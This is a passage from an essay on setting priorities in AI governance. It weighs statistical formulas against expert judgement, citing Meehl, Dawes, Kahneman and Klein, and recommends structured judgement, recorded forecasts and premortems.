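A shared rubric helps much less when experts disagree about what a good outcome is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers that AI models gave to mental health messages invented by the research team. The psychiatrists had similar training, the same instructions and the same eight-factor rubric. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, was between 0.09 and 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm,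 where a mistake could be fatal, and least about attention disorders.

Interviews suggested that the disagreement came from different priorities rather than carelessness. One psychiatrist put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Their average scores on some factors differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that represents nobody's view of good care. A sample of three psychiatrists can't show how common such disagreements are, but priority setting seems likely to have the same problem. Someone who cares mainly about extinction and someone who cares mainly about discrimination could fill in the same form carefully and still rank the same risks in opposite orders, and a more detailed form wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

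### Formulas against experts

The case for a fixed procedure rests on research that began in 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions by simple statistical formulas. The outcomes included success at university and whether patients would become violent. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* defines the "clinical" method as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion, and the "mechanical" method as a fixed procedure such as an equation. A committee that discusses a case and then votes is therefore using the clinical method, and its decision counts as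 human judgement.

The best-known summary, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covers 136 studies of human health and behaviour. It found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) divides the studies into 63 in which the formula did better, 65 with no difference and 8 in which the experts did better. So a formula usually did at least as well as an expert, but in about half the studies it was no more accurate. Even then, it could be worth using if it was quicker or cheaper.

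Formulas do well largely because they treat the same case the same way every time. In one study, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg then built a formula for each clinician that imitated only how that clinician used the test scores, without the day-to-day variation. For 26 of the 29, the formula was more accurate than the clinician.

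The weights in a formula often matter surprisingly little. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, looked at graduate students at the University of Oregon and asked how well different methods had predicted their teachers' later ratings:

| Method | Correlation with later ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee's judgement | 0.19 |
| Formula with statistically fitted weights | 0.38 |
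| Formula with equal weights | 0.48 |

The formulas used test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college. Equal weights make sense only after an analyst has put all the variables on a common scale. The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students, so it is imprecise, but Dawes reports the same pattern in other studies. Weights fitted to a small sample tend to reflect chance patterns in it. Fitted weights generally need at least 15 or 20 past cases per variable to beat equal weights, and AI governance rarely has that many comparable cases.

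Dawes also used a two-variable formula, how often couples made love minus how often they argued, to predict whether they were happy. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, adds that researchers should ask about happiness before the couples start counting, since the count may change the answer. Similarly, when researchers test whether an AI risk score predicts harm, the people who judge the harm should not have seen the score.

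In 1970, when his university had to cut fellowships, Dawes proposed dividing the cuts between departments with a points system for merit and need. Colleagues objected that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it had found cutting fellowships by intuition politically and ethically impossible. A procedure can therefore help make cuts acceptable, even before anyone knows whether it leads to better decisions.

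### How far this supports a formula for AI priorities

Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for building and using a good formula: confidence that it contains the right variables, an outcome that can be measured reliably, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and little chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. A company that reviews 1,000 AI systems a year may meet most of these conditions if it records which systems later cause trouble. Someone ranking potential AI catastrophes has no set of past cases and no outcome to measure, and the technology changes every few months.

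Canada's points questionnaire looks much like one of Dawes's formulas, since it adds up many simple answers. But Dawes's variables had a demonstrated relationship with the outcome. The Canadian points would deserve similar trust if systems with high scores turned out to do more harm than systems with low ones. Checking this matters more than the exact number of points for each answer, because formulas with different weights tend to rank most cases similarly when every variable is scored in the right direction. Still, if two variables are unrelated, a formula that counts one of them double has a correlation of only 0.80 with a formula that doubles the other, so the choice of weights could change the level of systems near a threshold. Risk matrices have the further problem that their broad bands discard information a formula would use.

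Dawes thought equal weights were sensible even when nobody could measure the outcome, provided that people knew which variables mattered and in which direction. Critics kept suggesting that better experts or more important outcomes would reverse the findings, but in 25 years they had produced no examples. The lack of examples is a fair reply to someone who simply prefers intuition, but it doesn't establish that a formula for catastrophic risk would be accurate, because all the evidence comes from outcomes that researchers could observe.

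### Choosing what to score

Dawes did not think a formula could replace experts altogether. People are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined tissue samples, rated several features and then rated the overall severity. The overall rating did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the features did.

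Defenders of craft think most of the skill lies in this earlier stage. In *Speaking Truth to Power: The Art and Craft of Policy Analysis* (1979), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that analysts construct policy problems, rather than finding them ready-made, by matching what people want with what the available means can achieve. A difficulty that nobody can do anything about is not yet a problem for policy. If he is right, nobody can complete a list of problems before looking for solutions. The five-person organisation, for example, could not have scored "compulsory outside audits" until someone had thought of audits as an answer to dangerous models.

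In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson tried to make priority setting routine by telling most US federal agencies to adopt a budgeting system that compared programmes by their objectives, costs and benefits. The government dropped the requirement in 1971. Wildavsky, who had watched the attempt, thought the system required calculations that nobody knew how to do, so agencies produced a great deal of paper that had little influence on decisions. AI governance teams risk repeating this failure when they require numbers that their staff can only guess, though one failure doesn't discredit every procedure.

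In *The Regulatory Craft* (2000), Malcolm Sparrow, a former British police detective who teaches at Harvard, makes the related argument that regulators should pick important problems and fix them. This is harder than it sounds because agencies tend to organise their work around inspections, licences and prosecutions, while a harm may cut across all of these. Sparrow compares a harm to a knot, which a skilled person studies to see how it holds together before pulling on any part of it.

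The size of the problem a regulator chooses strongly affects its chance of success. "AI-enabled fraud" is too broad to tackle as one problem, and a single fraudulent call is too small. A regulator could make progress on scams that use cloned voices to ask older people to send money through a particular payment service, because the service could delay such transfers. Sparrow provides a written sequence: nominate a problem, define it precisely, decide how to measure progress, design a response, carry it out and adjust it, then close the project. But two competent officials could follow every stage and still define different problems.

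Consistent scoring may not correct mistakes made at this stage. Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe software that looks for signs of human trafficking in online advertisements. Some features that developers treat as signs also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, and proposed indicators of forced labour appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. Two analysts could apply these indicators perfectly and still flag the same innocent people.

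People who treat priority-setting as a craft may still lack skill at it. Early in his career, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he knew each of them well. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt that he knew the next candidate well. An experienced grantmaker or lobbyist could be just as mistaken and never receive reports that show it.

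### When experience deserves trust

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that researchers agree that expertise in decision making exists but develops only under certain conditions. According to Kahneman and Klein, the environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues about what will happen, and people must have enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those clues.

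Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein had studied people who decide well under pressure, so their agreement carries some weight. Klein found that fire commanders usually considered only one plan. They recognised the type of fire, imagined how the plan would unfold and changed it if they foresaw a problem. Nurses in intensive care could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, although at first they couldn't explain how. Fires and infections give early signs, and people who deal with them soon learn whether they were right. By contrast, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked experts' long-term political forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

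Tasks in AI governance differ widely on both conditions. The judgements in this table follow from the nature of each task, not from tests of practitioners:

| Task | Are there reliable clues? | When does feedback arrive? | What deserves most trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating how long a draft or a test will take | Yes | Within weeks | Experience, checked against past projects |
| Judging what wording a committee will accept | Usually | Within weeks or months | People who deal with that committee |
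| Sorting common types of AI system for review | Probably | Often never, unless someone audits approvals | A written rule with audits |
| Choosing between grant applicants | Some | After a year or more, and only for those funded | Separate ratings, then judgement |
| Predicting whether a bill will pass | Some | After months or years | Past success rates, adjusted for the case |
| Estimating whether a law would prevent a catastrophe | Few or none | Perhaps never | Neither a formula nor an expert |
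| Comparing the chances of different AI catastrophes | Few or none | Perhaps never | Neither a formula nor an expert |

A person may be skilled at one of these tasks and not at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. A lobbyist who can reliably tell which senator will support an amendment may feel just as sure that the amendment would make AI safer. That confidence is poor evidence that the lobbyist is right, because people feel equally certain about skilled judgements and lucky guesses.

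Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor was infecting them by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients. Funders face a milder version of this problem. An applicant who receives $2 million will probably achieve more than one who receives nothing, and the funder may take the difference as proof of good selection. To better judge its selection, the funder would have to follow some of the applicants it narrowly rejected.

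Regularities may not last either. Someone who has tested AI models for three years has learned how past models fail, but a new model may fail differently. This affects formulas at least as much as people, because a scoring form will still produce a total as usual when an experienced tester might notice that something is odd.

For the last two rows of the table, a formula can make people agree without making them right. Expert judgment may do no better, which helps explain why expert estimates of catastrophe vary so much. Practitioners still have to choose, but they can break the question into parts, some of which produce feedback. For the incident-reporting law, staff could look at any place that has adopted one and check within a year or two whether developers report incidents. If developers there report almost nothing, the case for the campaign looks much weaker, whatever anyone believes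 about catastrophe.

### From individual initiative to formal roles

Responsible AI teams provide some evidence of what happens when a company turns personal judgement into procedure. Deng and colleagues found that studies from before 2023 mostly describe improvised work by individuals who cared about it. Developers discovered bias by accident or started checking for it after talking with a colleague. Some companies told staff to respond to public scandals, and ideally avoid them, instead of looking for harmful bias.

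Studies published since 2023 describe dedicated engineers, designers, ethicists and policy analysts. Many teams have regular procedures for testing fairness, and some consider it while they are still defining what a product should do. Staff record user-reported incidents in databases. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they described a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

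Formal roles make the work less dependent on whether a particular person notices a problem, but the work still requires skill. In more than 120 of the 161 studies, even people whose job includes responsible AI often lacked the expertise to do it well. Many learned on the job from mentors and colleagues. Teams also rewrote items on fairness checklists to fit their own products, which requires someone who understands both the product and the reason for the item.

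Many practitioners feared that their procedures were turning into "check-the-box" exercises. They mostly blamed a lack of time and staff, which suggests that formality is not the main cause. A reviewer who has 20 minutes instead of two days can only fill in a form, not use it to organise an investigation. Performance targets could make this worse if managers count completed documents rather than the problems those documents helped to find.

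The review cannot show whether formal roles reduced harm, since only two of the studies used controlled experiments and companies that welcome researchers may be more advanced than others. A company could test its own procedure with fairly little effort by checking whether any answer on 50 completed forms changed a product, a launch date or the level of review. If none did, staff are probably right that the procedure is box-ticking.

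### Structured judgement

Structured judgement is a middle position in which people make the decision but follow a set procedure to reach it. They rate each aspect of an option separately before forming an overall view, make their first estimates alone, and record forecasts that somebody later checks. The evidence for each part comes mainly from fields other than AI governance.

Rating features separately keeps one strong impression from influencing the other ratings. In the study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors' ratings of separate features were more useful than their overall impression. Kahneman gives another example in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), where he describes redesigning the Israeli army's interview for recruits. Interviewers asked factual questions about six traits and scored each trait before moving to the next. After scoring all six, they closed their eyes, imagined the recruit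 as a soldier and gave an overall score. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and the final intuitive score did just as well as the sum. Intuition seems to have been useful there because interviewers had gathered the facts first.

Independent estimates help because people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose each of three assessors is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates is typically wrong by about 6 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all three trained in the same place and read the same reports, the average is typically wrong by about 8 points. Adding more assessors of the same kind cannot bring that error below about 7 points. An organisation therefore gains more from adding one person with a different background than from adding several who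 think like its existing assessors.

Assessors should write down their estimates before they compare reasons, as in a Delphi study. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts the Delphi method for this purpose and recommends stating the initial probabilities behind more detailed models so that people can see where they differ. If two colleagues give a bill a 20% chance and a third gives it 60%, the third may know that a committee chair has just agreed to sponsor it. Averaging the estimates to 33% would lose that information. The psychiatrists, by contrast, disagreed about aims, and in that case the organisation has to choose between the aims openly or report both rankings.

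People can check whether their judgement deserves trust by recording their forecasts. Dawes advised clinicians to keep records of their own predictions, because people remember their successes and reinterpret their failures. In later forecasting tournaments run by Tetlock and colleagues, some people were consistently accurate on questions that mostly resolved within a year, and about an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly 10%. A small policy group could make 20 such forecasts a year, for example on whether a committee will hold a hearing by June. If it gives each a 70% chance, about 14 should come true. If only 8 do, chance is an unlikely explanation, because sound forecasts would do that badly only about one time in 200. The record can show whether the group overestimates its political influence, though not whether it is right about catastrophic risk.

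Kahneman and Klein also recommend a premortem. Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine that the plan has failed disastrously and spend two minutes writing down why. Each person then reads out their reasons, starting with the leader. The method draws on research that found people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. The premortem also makes it easier to express doubts once a team has grown attached to its plan.

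A dispute over police ammunition in Denver shows how separating the parts of a decision can work. In 1974 the police chief wanted to replace the standard bullet with a hollow-point one that would be more likely to stop an attacker. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts, and the argument became about which of the two bullets to choose.

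Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, whose work Dawes describes, separated the questions of value from the questions of fact. Policymakers told them that a bullet should stop an attacker from firing back, avoid serious injury and avoid harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each available bullet on these three aims without saying which bullet they preferred. The policymakers couldn't agree on the relative importance of the aims, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The bullet they identified stopped attackers more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure people. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

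Most of the benefit probably came from the separate ratings, not the weights. Only eight bullets had no rival that beat them on both stopping power and safety, so any reasonable weighting would have chosen one of those eight. The Denver experts also had an advantage that AI governance lacks, because people can test claims about ballistics.

The five-person organisation could use the same division of labour. Its board would decide how much it cares about catastrophes compared with everyday harms. Staff, working alone at first, would rate each campaign's likely effect, chance of adoption, neglectedness and need for the engineer's time. Before adding up the ratings, they would drop any campaign with almost no chance of adoption, since high ratings on the other criteria can't make up for that. After a discussion and a premortem, they would choose campaigns, write down what they expected to happen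 by midyear, and set a date to review the choice. If this took each of the five people two days, it would use 10 of the year's 1,000 working days. It would be worth the time if the chosen campaigns did just over 1% more good than the ones they would have picked anyway.
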